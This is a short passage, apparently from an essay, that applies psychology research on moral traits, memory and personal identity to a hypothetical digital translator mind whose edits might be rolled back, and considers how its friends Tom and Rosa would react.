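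These studies are about how people see others, but the translator is asking about itself. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that losing your memories might matter more to you than to your friends. But Stanley, Henne and De Brigard (2019) cite evidence that people treat moral traits as defining their own selves too. Neither finding shows what a digital mind would care about or whether the restored mind is the same one.

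The studies do suggest how the mind's friends might react. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of related research, reports that moral change, for better or worse, makes someone seem like a different person more than memory loss does. Tom might feel that he had his old friend back. Rosa has only known the edited mind, so she would see the rollback as a change of character. Among the patients' families, moral change was associated with worse relationships with the patient, and the sense that the patient had become a different person statistically accounted for the link. Rosa could therefore lose interest in the friendship even if the mind remembered all their conversations.
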